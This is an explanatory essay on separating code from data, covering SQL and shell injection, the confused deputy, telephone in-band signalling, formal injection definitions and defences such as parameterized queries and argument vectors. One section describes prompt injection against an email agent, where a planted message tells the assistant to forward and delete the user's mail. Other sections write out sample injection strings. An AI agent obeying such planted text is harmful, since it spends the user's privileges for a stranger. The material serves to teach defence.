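# Separating code from data in interpreters, and why instruction-following models have no equivalent

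## Interpreters, and whose instructions they carry out

An interpreter is a program that takes instructions as text and carries them out. One example is the shell of an operating system. When a person types `rm report.txt`, the shell starts the program that deletes that file. Another is a database engine, which looks up or changes records in response to queries in a language called SQL. The text that reaches an interpreter usually consists of code, which determines what operations the interpreter carries out, and data, which those operations work on and which should not start any operation itself. In the command above, `rm` is code and `report.txt` is data.

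An injection is an attack in which someone supplies text as data and the interpreter treats it as code. Programmers have reliable ways to prevent injection in SQL and in shells, and the attack still works there mainly when they don't use them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants, also act on instructions in text, but they have no mechanism that guarantees the same protection. How much this matters depends on what the program is allowed to do, and for whom.

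### What a program needs to be allowed to do

Composing Programs' *Interpreters for Languages with Abstraction*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains how an interpreter for Scheme, a small programming language, works. A parser turns the text into nested expressions, and an evaluator handles each expression according to its form. A number evaluates to itself, and a name evaluates to the value it stands for. For a call, the evaluator works out the arguments and applies the procedure to them. None of these rules is specific to factorials, yet when a user types in a definition of the factorial function, the interpreter becomes a machine that computes factorials. The textbook calls the interpreter a universal machine because it takes in the description of another machine and behaves as that machine.

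The same text can therefore be both code and data. To the user, `(+ 2 2)` is an instruction to add. To the programmer who wrote the interpreter, it is a sequence of symbols to process by fixed rules, much as a mailing program processes a list of addresses. Python's `eval` function takes the string `'2+2'` and returns 4, while `print` displays the same string as the characters 2+2. Whether a string is code depends on what a program does with it and cannot be determined from the string alone.

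Another consequence concerns privileges. A privilege is permission from the system to perform an operation, such as reading a certain file or sending a message from a certain account. A principal is a person or system on whose behalf a program acts, and whose rights should limit what the program does. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial that gave computer security much of its vocabulary, describe the principal as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". In their airline example, a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for people whose names the agent can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the list of everyone on the flight. The airline might not let reservation agents print the list, so that a police request for it goes to someone senior enough to decide.

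One of the eight design principles in the same paper is least privilege, which means that every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also saves labour, because when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

To apply the principle, someone has to know what the job requires, which is easy for a clock. Andreas Kling wrote one in about 120 lines for the menu bar of SerenityOS, an operating system developed by volunteers. The clock checks the time every second and redraws the digits if the time has changed. It also gives up most of its privileges through `pledge`, a system call from another operating system, OpenBSD. With this call a program declares which groups of operations it will need from then on. OpenBSD's manual page *pledge(2)* lists about three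 dozen groups, and the system kills a program for attempting most operations outside the groups it declared. A program can shorten its list later but can never lengthen it. Kling's clock declares seven groups when it starts, drops three of them once it has connected to the display, and then limits itself to reading a single folder of resources. An attacker who took control of the running clock could not change a file, start another program or open a network connection. Kling could keep the list short because the source code shows everything the clock will ever do.

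OpenBSD's developers tried the same exercise on a shell. In October 2015 Theo de Raadt, the project's founder, worked out which groups the system's Korn shell needed, and commented in the OpenBSD change log: "It looks like a lot of abilities, but hey, this is a shell". A year later, the list in OpenBSD's *main.c* (2016), the file in which the shell starts up, covered reading, writing, creating and removing files, changing their attributes, starting processes and running other programs. It did not cover network connections, but the shell can still start a program that opens them. A program started by the shell does not inherit the shell's `pledge` restrictions. It begins with none unless the shell has set some for it in advance, and the shell sets none.

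A reader of the project's mailing list asked whether this was a hole. In a message kept by The Mail Archive, a developer replied that it was entirely desirable: "It is what a shell does. It runs other programs." A shell under tighter limits could not start programs with the full functions of the system, and the developer asked what kind of system that would be. The developer still saw some value in the declaration, because an attacker who exploits a bug in the shell can no longer open a connection directly and has to go through another program, which takes more work. This protects against faults in the interpreter, but not against a harmful command that reaches the shell in the ordinary way, since running commands is the shell's job.

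A shell's source code therefore shows what the shell can do, but what it does on a given run depends on the commands it receives. In practice, an operating system lets a shell act with the privileges of whoever logged in, which is sensible as long as that person also writes the commands.

### The confused deputy

Some programs act for more than one principal at a time. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Hardy called the story "nearly true" because he had changed inessential details.

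Tymshare offered its customers a compiler that could write debugging output to a file the customer named. The compiler also collected statistics on how customers used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because it had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

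The customer had no right to write to BILL. The compiler had that right for a different purpose and used it on the customer's behalf. Hardy explained that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the customer who started it and the licence, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. He called such a program a confused deputy. In general, a confused deputy is a program that has a privilege and is induced to use it by someone who lacks it.

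The compiler at Tymshare treated the file name as data throughout, so no injection took place. Even perfect separation of code from data would not have saved the billing records, because the fault was in whose rights the compiler used.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found each inadequate. The compiler could refuse any output file in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the name BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities before opening a file, but some applications soon needed more than two, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. Meanwhile, the rule for deciding whether a program could open a file had grown to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

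Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to a particular object. The customer gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name. The ticket identifies the file and carries the right to write to it. A customer with no right to the billing file has no ticket for it, and the compiler uses its own ticket only for the statistics file. This solves the problem because the choice of file and the right to write to it are no longer determined separately. Hardy had an interest in this solution, since his employer, Key Logic, had built an operating system on capabilities, but his argument does not depend on that product.

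### Commands and content on one line

Hardy's compiler at least received the file name as a separate item. In other systems, commands and content arrive mixed together. For decades, exchanges in the American long-distance telephone network controlled calls by sending one another audible tones over the same line that carried the conversation. Engineers call this in-band signalling. Its practical advantage was that any line good enough for speech could also carry the tones.

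It also let callers send commands. In the 1960s, as the security technologist Bruce Schneier recounts in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), a person could make free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone. The phone hacker John Draper noticed that a plastic whistle from a cereal box produced the right tone. Others imitated the tones that registered coins dropping into the phone, or those that repair equipment used. AT&T, which ran the network, could stop a particular trick by changing the tones, making them more complicated or trying to keep them secret, but the equipment still could not tell a tone sent by another exchange from one made by a caller.

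The whole class of tricks ended when control signals moved off the individual voice lines and onto a channel of their own. The equipment that set up calls no longer took signals from the caller's line, so whistling had no effect at any pitch. *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (1978), a Bell Labs article, describes the introduction of such a system. Preventing fraud does not appear to have been the main motive, since the article's abstract mentions higher speed and a much larger capacity for signals. A later version of the design, Signaling System 7, became a standard in the 1980s.

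### Language models, tools and agents

A language model is a neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of text rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes which token is likely to come next. Software picks a token based on that prediction, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again, building a reply one token at a time. The context is all the text the model is given when it produces its next output.

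A model alone only produces text. To let it act, developers connect it to tools, which are ordinary software functions that do things like search the web, read mail or run shell commands. A model combined with tools is called an agent. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes the usual cycle. The context begins with the developer's instructions, which include a list of the tools, followed by the user's request. The agent passes the entire context to the model, which outputs either a final answer for the user or a call to one of the tools. If the output is a call, the agent runs the tool, appends the result to the context and passes everything to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

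An agent thus has the same difficulty with least privilege as a shell. Its program is short and general, and what it does depends on text that arrives while it runs. A person at a shell prompt writes all the commands, but an agent's context also contains whatever its tools have fetched. Kim and colleagues point out that any part of that context can affect the next action, and that current agents by default run as a single principal with access to every tool at all times.

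Suppose an email assistant has tools to read the user's inbox, read the user's calendar and send mail from the user's account. The user asks it to answer a message from someone who wants to meet next week. The assistant opens the message, checks the calendar for a free hour and sends a reply. This ordinary task requires all three privileges, so applying least privilege to the task as a whole removes none of them.

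Anybody who knows the user's address can put text into that inbox. Schneier gives the example of a message that tells the assistant to forward the three most interesting recent emails to an outside address, then delete them and the message itself. The assistant has the right to read the user's mail and to send mail in the user's name, and the sender has neither right. If the assistant complies, it uses the user's privileges for a stranger, as the compiler used Tymshare's for a customer. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. It combines the two problems described so far: commands arrive through the same channel as content, and the program that acts on them holds rights that their author lacks. The technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who signs as David C, calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in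 *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), because he thinks a classical confused deputy can be repaired and a model cannot.

If only the user's request sets an agent's privileges, the assistant keeps all three tools while it reads other people's messages, and any stranger whose message it opens can use them too. David C reports a stricter rule from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under that rule, the forged instruction to forward mail fails. But the person who asked for a meeting has no right to read the user's calendar either, so the assistant can't check it for a free hour.

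## How text supplied as data becomes code in SQL and the shell

Many of the SQL and shell commands a website runs contain text that visitors wrote. The site's software builds a command by joining text its programmer wrote to text submitted through a form, then passes the result to the interpreter as a single string. An injection succeeds when the interpreter parses that string differently from how the programmer expected.

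### A query built from strings

Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), describe a page of an online store that lists a customer's saved credit card numbers. The customer enters a user name and picks a type of card from a menu, which the form sends as a number. The program then joins the pieces:

```
"SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname='" + name + "' AND cardtype=" + type
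```

For a customer called John who picks card type 2, the database engine receives this:

```
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2
```

The engine's parser splits the string into words, symbols and quoted strings, and arranges them in a tree according to SQL's grammar. The condition after `WHERE` becomes a tree with `AND` at the top and a comparison on each side. The engine then returns the card number from each account that satisfies both comparisons.

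An attacker can bypass the menu, because a browser can send any text its user gives it. If the attacker sends `2 OR 1=1` as the card type, the condition becomes `uname='John' AND cardtype=2 OR 1=1`. SQL groups `AND` before `OR`, as arithmetic groups multiplication before addition, so the parser now puts `OR` at the top of the tree. The checks on name and card type are on one side of the `OR`, and `1=1` is on the other. Since 1 always equals 1, every account satisfies the condition, and the page displays every card number in the store.

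The engine correctly evaluated a valid query. Nothing in the string showed which characters came from the programmer and which came from the visitor.

As a defence, the page escaped its input by doubling every single quote, so that a visitor could not end the quoted user name early and continue with SQL. But the card type is a number and has no quotes around it, so an attacker could add SQL there without using a quote. Checks that input is numeric can fail too. In *Sound and Precise Analysis of Web Applications for Injection Vulnerabilities*, Wassermann and Su found a page in Utopia News Pro, a real news management system, that was supposed to accept only numeric user IDs. Its test looked for a digit anywhere in the input instead of requiring every character to be a digit. An attacker could send a 1, a quote to close the string, a semicolon to end the query, and then a command to delete the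 table of user accounts.

According to eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009), the earliest known published account of SQL injection appeared in the hacker magazine Phrack on Christmas Day 1998. It was part of *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, an article by rain.forest.puppy, whom eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013) identifies as Jeff Forristal. The article showed that Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 would run two consecutive statements on the same line. If a page pasted a visitor's input into a query to look up a telephone number, the visitor could enter `5551212 select * from table1` and the server would run both queries. If the programmer's query continued after the input, the visitor could add `--`, which makes the server treat the rest of the line as a comment.

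As rain.forest.puppy pointed out, an attacker does not need the database's login name and password, because the page has already logged in. The added command runs on the page's connection and "can, and will, go wherever the normal pages/SQL can go." The sample page in the article connected as `sa`, the server's administrator account. A colleague had reported this to Microsoft, which replied that it was not a problem. The article recommended passing the visitor's text to the server as parameters, separately from the SQL.

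Not every database let an attacker add a second statement to a query. In 2000 rain.forest.puppy agreed with a reader of Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, that MySQL did not. But the attack on the card page needs no second statement, because `OR 1=1` only extends the condition of the query that the programmer wrote.

### A shell command built from a file name

Suppose a website counts the lines in files that people upload. Its program joins `wc -l `, the command for counting lines, to the file's name and passes the resulting string to a shell. For `report.txt`, the string is `wc -l report.txt`. The shell splits it at the spaces and runs the program `wc` with the arguments `-l` and `report.txt`.

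Someone then uploads a file named `report.txt; rm *`, which is a legal name on Unix systems. The shell receives `wc -l report.txt; rm *`. An unquoted semicolon ends a command, so the shell parses this as two commands instead of the one the programmer intended. It counts the lines of `report.txt`, replaces the asterisk with the names of the files in the current folder, and deletes those files. The whole file name should have been a single argument of `wc`, but in the resulting parse tree only `report.txt` is an argument of `wc`, and `rm *` is a separate command.

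A file name can cause problems even without an attacker. If a user uploads `annual report.txt`, the shell splits the name at the space, and `wc` tries to open two files, `annual` and `report.txt`.

A setuid program runs with the rights of its owner instead of those of the person who started it. Su and Wassermann point out that if a program with this flaw is setuid and its owner is root, the system's administrator, any user who can start the program can run any command as root. Like Hardy's compiler, the program is a confused deputy, but here the attacker chooses the operation as well as the file.

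### Input as one branch of the tree

A program that blocks attacks automatically needs a definition of an attack, as does anyone who wants to prove that a defence works, even though programmers can recognize these examples without one. Su and Wassermann proposed what they described as the first formal definition, based on where the input appears in the parse tree.

In John's query, each input fills its own branch of the tree. One node has exactly the characters `John` below it, and another has exactly the character `2`. When the attacker sends `2 OR 1=1`, the `2` goes under the comparison with `cardtype` but the `OR` goes to the top of the tree, so no node has exactly the characters `2 OR 1=1` below it.

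The definition begins with a policy, a set of grammar symbols that the programmer allows input to stand for, such as numbers and the contents of quoted strings. A valid syntactic form is any string that one of these symbols can generate. A query is an attack if it parses and at least one of its inputs is not a valid syntactic form at its place in the parse tree. A query that doesn't parse doesn't count as an attack, because the engine won't run it.

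Wassermann and Su later restated the core of this as syntactic confinement. Write the query as σ₁σ₂σ₃, where σ₂ is the input and the rest is the text around it. The input is confined if the grammar has a symbol X such that

S ⇒* σ₁Xσ₃ ⇒* σ₁σ₂σ₃

Here S is the symbol from which the grammar derives every query, and ⇒* means "expands, in some number of steps, to". The condition means that the grammar can derive the whole query with a placeholder X where the input belongs, then expand X into the input without changing anything around it. The input `2` meets this condition with X standing for a number, but no symbol can serve as X for `2 OR 1=1`.

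To apply the definition, a program has to know which part of the finished query is input. Su and Wassermann put a marker before and after each input as it arrives, and the markers travel with the text as the program copies and joins it. They then extend the grammar. For each symbol u in the policy they add a symbol uᵃ, which stands for either a plain u or a u between markers, and they replace u with uᵃ wherever it occurs on the right-hand side of a rule. With « and » as the markers, the new rule for numbers is:

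```
numᵃ ::= num | « num »
```

The extended grammar accepts `cardtype=«2»`. It rejects `cardtype=«2 OR 1=1»` because after the `2` the parser needs a closing marker and finds `OR`. If the marked query parses, the checker removes the markers and sends the query to the database; otherwise, it blocks the query. Su and Wassermann proved that this procedure lets a query through exactly when the query is grammatical and not an attack by their definition.

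Their implementation, SQLCHECK, used random four-letter strings as markers because filters in web applications usually leave letters unchanged. They tested it on five web applications, each in a PHP and a JSP version, using requests that another research group had compiled from published security advisories and similar sources. Across the five applications in each language, SQLCHECK blocked all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests. A check took about 3 milliseconds.

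These results show that the program implements the definition correctly and is fast enough to use. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform against determined attackers, because nobody had designed the attacks to defeat SQLCHECK. Su and Wassermann noted that an attacker could defeat it by trying possible markers until one worked, and suggested escaping any marker that appeared in the input. The test could reveal a fault in the definition only if the collection included an attack that the definition overlooks.

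### Values and everything else

Ray and Ligatti argued in *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012) that input can be an attack even when it fills a single branch of the query's parse tree. Suppose a query ends with `pin=` and the visitor enters `exit()`. The engine calls a function instead of comparing a number, and the attacker may be able to shut the database down. The input still fills its own branch, because the grammar treats a function call as a single expression. The same is true of `1000>GLOBAL`, which compares 1,000 with a variable in the database. An attacker can change the number with each query, observe whether the condition holds, and halve the range of possible values each time until only the right one is left.

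Ray and Ligatti's own definition depends on whether each character of the input belongs to a closed value, regardless of branches. A value is a term with nothing left to evaluate, such as the number 2 or the string `'John'`. It is closed if it contains no variable that still needs replacing, so `(4, 5)` is a closed value and `(4, x)` is not. A closed value causes no computation by itself. They define code as every character of a program that is not part of a closed value, including spaces and comments between terms. A code injection occurs when at least one character copied from untrusted input is code.

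A list of keywords is not enough to identify code. `TRUE` is a keyword, but it is a closed value and therefore not code. The number 40 is a closed value in `age=40`, but it is code in `CHAR(40)` because it is part of the type of a column that holds 40 characters.

Ray and Ligatti compared the two definitions on eleven queries. In the table, "branch" means SQLCHECK's definition, with a policy loose enough to allow function calls and comparisons, and "closed value" means Ray and Ligatti's own.

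| Query or part of it | Text from the user | Attack by branch? | Attack by closed value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `password='' OR 1=1 --'` | `' OR 1=1 --` | Yes | Yes |
| `pin=exit()` | `exit()` | No | Yes |
| `flag=1000>GLOBAL` | `1000>GLOBAL` | No | Yes |
| `filename='f.e'` | `f` and `e`, separately | Yes | No |
| `pin=exit()` | `exit` | No | Yes |
| `pin=aaaa()` | `aaaa` | No | Yes |
| `flag=TRUE` | `TRUE` | No | No |
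| `flag=aaaa` | `aaaa` | No | Yes |
| `password=password` | the second `password` | No | Yes |
| `CREATE TABLE t (name CHAR(40))` | `40` | No | Yes |
| `name='x'` | `'x'` | No | No |

The definitions disagree on eight of the eleven queries. Ray and Ligatti picked the queries to bring out the differences, so this count doesn't estimate how often the definitions would disagree in practice. The count also depends on the policy. A strict policy that accepts only complete numbers, complete strings and constants such as `TRUE` would block `exit()`, `1000>GLOBAL` and the variable names, leaving two disagreements. One is the file name, where the program joins a name and an extension and neither fills a branch by itself. The other is `CHAR(40)`. *Diglossia*, a 2013 paper by Son, McKinley and Shmatikov about a detection tool of the same name, adopts the closed-value definition but departs from it here,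 calling the case a matter of opinion and treating the 40 as a value.

Su and Wassermann left the policy open because some programs, such as the bug tracker Bugzilla, have to accept pieces of SQL as input. Bugzilla lets its users save search conditions and run them later. The policy in Su and Wassermann's own test allowed names as well as literals and arithmetic, so an input of `password` produces `password=password`, which is true for every row that has a password. Ray and Ligatti count all untrusted code as injected, whether or not the programmer wanted it. They compare this with memory safety, where a violation is still a violation even if a programmer commits it on purpose to make a program faster. Their argument is persuasive for detection, because a checker can inspect the program but not the programmer's intentions. Their definition also means that phpMyAdmin, a tool for entering database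 commands, exhibits code injection whenever someone uses it.

Both definitions can classify a query as an attack even when it has the same shape as a harmless one. Son and colleagues give an example from minibill, a real PHP program whose login query contains `email='...' AND password='...'`. An attacker enters `no\` as the address and `AND others='any` as the password. The backslash makes the database read the next quote as an ordinary character, so the first string continues through the programmer's own `AND password=` and ends at the quote after it. The query still has two comparisons joined by `AND`, but the password check is now inside a string. This is an attack under both definitions because the attacker's `AND others=` neither fills a branch nor belongs to a value. A tool that looks only for a change of shape would miss it.

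Ray and Ligatti also proved, for a simplified SQL, that if a program always copies some input unchanged into its queries, an attacker can inject code through it. They proved this by constructing the attack. If the input lands inside a quoted string, for instance, the attacker closes the string, adds an operator and a variable, and opens a new string, which the programmer's quote closes. Preventing injection therefore requires inspecting the input, altering it or keeping it out of the query text.

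### What the definitions presuppose

Both definitions require a grammar that matches the interpreter's. Otherwise the checker and the interpreter may build different parse trees from the same string. Even a matching grammar is sometimes not enough. Ray and Ligatti observe that in a language that writes both dates and division with slashes, `1/1/11` could be a date or two divisions, and only the meaning of the surrounding program determines which.

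The closed-value definition also assumes that values are inert. A language model's input contains no such values, and even conventional interpreters have broken this assumption. A message on Bugtraq reported that Microsoft's Jet database engine, which Access uses, could run program code embedded in string expressions, and through it operating system commands. Bash, a widely used Unix shell, had a similar flaw called Shellshock. Lecture slides from the University of Porto show how an environment variable, a named piece of text that programs inherit when they start, could contain an empty function definition followed by a command. Bash ran the command on starting up, even if nothing used the variable. Many web servers copied parts of each visitor's request into such variables, so attackers could reach Bash from outside. Whitelaw (2015) showed in *Precise Detection of Injection Attacks on Concrete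 Systems* that a checker could still detect these attacks precisely, but only by observing Bash as it ran.

Finally, the checker needs a record of where each character came from. Su and Wassermann's markers provide one, and Ray and Ligatti assume that the system labels untrusted characters and keeps the labels attached whenever the program copies the text. Both are difficult in practice. Input arrives through forms, cookies and other channels, and it may be stored in a database for months before a program puts it into a query. In some earlier systems, tracking individual characters slowed programs by many thousands of percent. Diglossia reduces this slowdown by keeping a second copy of every string that depends on user input. In that copy it writes the program's own characters in a different alphabet, such as Korean, and leaves the user's unchanged, so any code in ordinary letters must have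 come from the user. In tests on ten web applications, it detected all 25 attacks that Son and colleagues tried, with no noticeable delay.

### Influence without injection

The origin of text can be lost even when the labels that track it work perfectly. Ray and Ligatti describe a program that reads its input one letter at a time. If the letter is an *a*, the program prints an *a* from its own source code, and it does the same for every other character. Its output is identical to its input, so an attacker can make it produce any query. But because the program never copies a character from the input, no injection takes place under their definition.

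They define code interference to cover such cases. A program is open to it if changing only the untrusted input can change the code in the queries the program produces. This definition covers the letter-by-letter program, but it also covers harmless ones. Suppose a bank's website lets customers see their balance in a currency of their choice. If a customer chooses a foreign currency, the program adds a multiplication by the exchange rate to its query. The customer's choice has changed the code, but the programmer wrote the multiplication and decided when to include it. Forbidding all code interference would forbid this useful and safe design.

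Input can still affect the result of a program that is free of code interference. In John's query, the name determines whose card numbers are returned, but the programmer wrote the comparison that uses it. Preventing injection stops input from adding operations, but does not guarantee that the existing operations will have an acceptable outcome for every value. Ray and Ligatti mention a visitor who enters `TRUE` where a query expects a text password. This adds no code to the query, but the type mismatch may still make the program fail.

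Buro and Mastroeni's *Abstract Code Injection* describes how input made up only of values can break a rule the programmer meant to enforce. A music service lets customers on its free plan add one copyrighted song a month. It pastes the number of the chosen song onto the end of a list of permitted songs in a query, so a customer who sends `83, 43, 23` instead of `83` gets three songs. Another website uses nearly the same query to let people download several documents at once, and its programmer expects a list of numbers. Any fixed rule about the form of the input is therefore wrong for one of the two sites. If the music service starts to allow two songs a month, an input of two numbers becomes safe even though the query hasn't changed. Buro and Mastroeni propose that the programmer specify which results are safe, so that a monitor can check the program against that specification while it runs.

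## How escaping, parameterized queries and argument vectors keep data from being run

Escaping leaves the data inside the command but rewrites it so that the parser reads it literally. Parameterized queries and argument vectors keep the data out of the text that the interpreter parses. Escaping gives the weakest protection because it works only if the programmer chooses an escaping function that matches how the parser reads each character at that position in the command.

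### Escaping

A website can try to prevent injection by rejecting input that contains special characters, but as Su and Wassermann point out, a site that forbids single quotes may turn away a customer called O'Brian. Escaping lets the site accept the name. Inside a quoted string, SQL reads two single quotes in a row as one literal quote, so the program doubles each quote in the input before joining the pieces:

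```
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname='O''Brian' AND cardtype=2
```

The parser treats everything between the outer quotes as one string, so the engine looks for O'Brian. If an attacker enters `' OR 1=1 --`, the condition becomes `uname=''' OR 1=1 --'`, and the engine looks for a customer named `' OR 1=1 --`.

Doubling quotes works only inside a quoted string. It does nothing for the unquoted card type, since `2 OR 1=1` contains no quote to double. No other escaping rule would help, because SQL has no way to write `OR` as part of a number. The program has to either convert the input to a number and reject it if the conversion fails, or put quotes around the escaped value and let the engine convert the string.

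Names of tables and columns need their own escaping rule. *Command Execution Functions*, a chapter in the manual for the PostgreSQL database engine, describes separate functions for values and names. `PQescapeLiteral` escapes a value and adds the single quotes that must surround it. `PQescapeIdentifier` escapes the name of a table, column or function and adds double quotes. A related function, `PQescapeStringConn`, escapes a value but leaves the programmer to add the surrounding quotes. A programmer who forgets them recreates the flaw in the card page, even though the program escapes all its input.

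The shell interprets text differently depending on the quotes around it. It reads every character between single quotes literally, but it still runs any command written inside `$(...)` between double quotes. Python's `shlex.quote` function makes a file name safe by wrapping it in single quotes. If a programmer then pastes the result between double quotes, the single quotes become ordinary characters. The shell would then run the command in a file name such as `$(rm *)`, deleting files in the current folder.

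The right escaping rule depends on where the text ends up, so a program can't apply it when the text arrives. PHP, the language of many early websites, tried to do so with a feature called magic quotes, which put a backslash before every quote in submitted forms. PHP had no information about whether the text would go into an SQL string, a number, a shell command or a web page. Numeric fields stayed open to attack, and customers saw names like O'Brian displayed as O\\'Brian. PHP's developers removed the feature in 2012.

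Even in the right position, escaping can fail if the escaping function and the database decode bytes into characters differently. In GBK, an encoding for Chinese, some characters take two bytes, and the second can have the same value as a backslash. Suppose an attacker sends the byte BF followed by a quote, and an escaping function that handles one byte at a time puts a backslash before the quote. A database that reads the text as GBK combines BF and the backslash into one Chinese character, so the quote ends the string. PostgreSQL's older function `PQescapeString` can't adjust to a connection's encoding because it has no access to the connection. The manual calls the function a security hazard in programs with more than one connection at a time.

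*Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert to software manufacturers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, describes techniques for sanitizing input as "brittle, difficult to enforce at scale" and often possible to bypass. This criticism applies more to large programs than to single queries. A correctly escaped value in a quoted string is safe, but a programmer has to escape input correctly everywhere it enters a command, and an attacker needs only one mistake.

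### Parameterized queries

A parameterized query has placeholders where the values belong, and the program supplies the values separately. The query on the card page becomes:

```
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname=? AND cardtype=?
```

SQLite is a database engine that runs inside other programs, and its interface makes the stages easy to see. SQLite's *Prepared Statement Object* compares the SQL text to a program's source code and the prepared statement to the compiled program. As the SQLite introduction for programmers explains, the work happens in three calls:

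1. `sqlite3_prepare` parses the text and compiles it into byte-code, a list of simple instructions. For the card page, the parser builds the same tree as for John's query, but it has no values yet, so each question mark becomes an instruction to fetch whatever is in a numbered slot.
2. `sqlite3_bind` puts a value into a slot. A slot that the program never fills contains NULL, SQL's mark for a missing value.
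3. `sqlite3_step` runs the byte-code until it reaches the first matching row, and later calls continue from there.

Characters can become operations only while the parser is reading them, and the parser finishes before any value arrives. If an attacker sends `2 OR 1=1` as the card type, the program puts a string of eight characters into the second slot. Because the parser never reads the `OR`, the byte-code compares the whole string with the card type in each row, finds no match and returns no rows. For the same reason, Ray and Ligatti's `exit()` becomes a harmless string of six characters.

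SQLite allows a placeholder only where the grammar would allow a constant (a string, a number, a block of binary data or NULL), so a bound value is always treated as a single constant. Unlike the checkers described earlier, a parameterized query needs no second grammar and no record of where each character came from, because the engine's own parser reads the query and the program never mixes data into the query text.

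PostgreSQL usually runs on a separate machine, so the separation has to survive a trip over a network. PostgreSQL's *Overview* of its protocol describes two ways to send a query. In the simple one, the program sends a single string, and the server parses it and runs it immediately. The extended one has separate steps:

- The parse step turns the text of the query into a prepared statement. It also works out which tables and columns the names refer to.
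- The bind step combines the prepared statement with values to make what PostgreSQL calls a portal, a statement that is ready to run.
- The execute step runs the portal.

Every message in normal operation starts with one byte for its type and four bytes for its length, and inside a bind message each value comes after its own length. The server finds the end of a value by counting bytes instead of looking for a closing mark, so no quote or semicolon can end the value early. SQLCHECK's random markers, by contrast, protected a query only as long as an attacker couldn't guess them.

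A placeholder's data type adds a further check. Unless the program specifies a type, PostgreSQL infers one from the surrounding query, so it treats a placeholder compared with an integer column as an integer. The server then rejects `2 OR 1=1` because the text isn't a valid integer. The extended protocol also accepts at most one command at a time, while the simple protocol accepts several separated by semicolons. PostgreSQL's documentation describes the one-command limit as an extra defence against injection.

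Programmers who pass values as parameters should not also escape them. The manual says that escaping a separately supplied value is "neither necessary nor correct", since the database would treat the extra characters as part of the data and store O'Brian with two apostrophes.

Security was not the only reason for separating a query from its values, just as it was not the only reason for the telephone network's separate signalling channel. According to SQLite's documentation, preparing a statement often takes at least as long as running it, so a program saves time by preparing it once and binding new values for each run. PostgreSQL's documentation lists flexibility and performance as the benefits of the extended protocol. According to CISA and the FBI, MySQL, the database behind many websites, gained prepared statements in 2004. That was about five and a half years after rain.forest.puppy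 had recommended parameters to users of Microsoft's server.

Some libraries offer placeholders without using this protocol. They escape each value, paste it into the query and send the database one finished string. PDO, PHP's standard database library, does this by default with MySQL. The programmer's code looks the same either way, but with this method its safety depends on the library's escaping, including how it handles character encodings.

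### Argument vectors

A C program on a Unix system can call `system()` to run a command. The function takes one string and starts a shell to parse it. The program can also call `execve()`, which asks the operating system to run a particular program file and takes the arguments as a list of separate strings, the argument vector. In simplified notation, the two ways to count the lines of the file with the hostile name are:

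```
system("wc -l report.txt; rm *")

execve("/usr/bin/wc", ["wc", "-l", "report.txt; rm *"], environment)
```

The shell finds two commands in the first case, but no shell runs in the second. The operating system copies the three strings, the first of which is by convention the program's own name, into the new program's memory. `wc` then opens the file called `report.txt; rm *` and counts its lines. Each string ends with a zero byte, which a Unix file name can't contain, so nothing in a file name can start another argument. The change also fixes the ordinary bug with `annual report.txt`, because the space no longer splits the file name.

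`execve()` replaces the program that calls it, so a program that needs to keep running first copies itself, and the copy makes the call. Most languages hide this step. In Python, `subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", name])` passes a vector, while `subprocess.run("wc -l " + name, shell=True)` passes a string to a shell.

Programmers often choose the shell because it does useful work. It replaces `*` with a list of files, sends one program's output to another and writes results to files. Without a shell, `rm *` tries to delete a single file whose name is an asterisk. A program that needs these features can keep its shell script fixed and pass the data as a numbered argument:

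```
["sh", "-c", "wc -l \"$1\" | sort", "sh", name]
```

Passing a file name to a shell script as `$1` resembles using a parameterized query. The shell parses the script before it replaces `$1` with the file name, so a semicolon or other command separator in the name doesn't start a new command. The quotes around `$1` still matter, because without them the shell would split the name at spaces and expand any asterisk in it.

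An argument vector does not change whose rights the new program uses. If the line-counting program is setuid and owned by root, `wc` uses root's rights to open whatever file the user names. The attacker can no longer choose the operation but can still choose the file, as Tymshare's customer did.

### Making the safe form the default

A database can't detect whether a programmer used parameters properly. If the program has already pasted a visitor's name into a template, the database will still prepare it, since the finished text looks like any other query. CISA and the FBI therefore recommend that manufacturers check new code before accepting it and give their developers libraries that use the secure method by default. One way to build such a library is to make pasted text a different type from text the programmer wrote.

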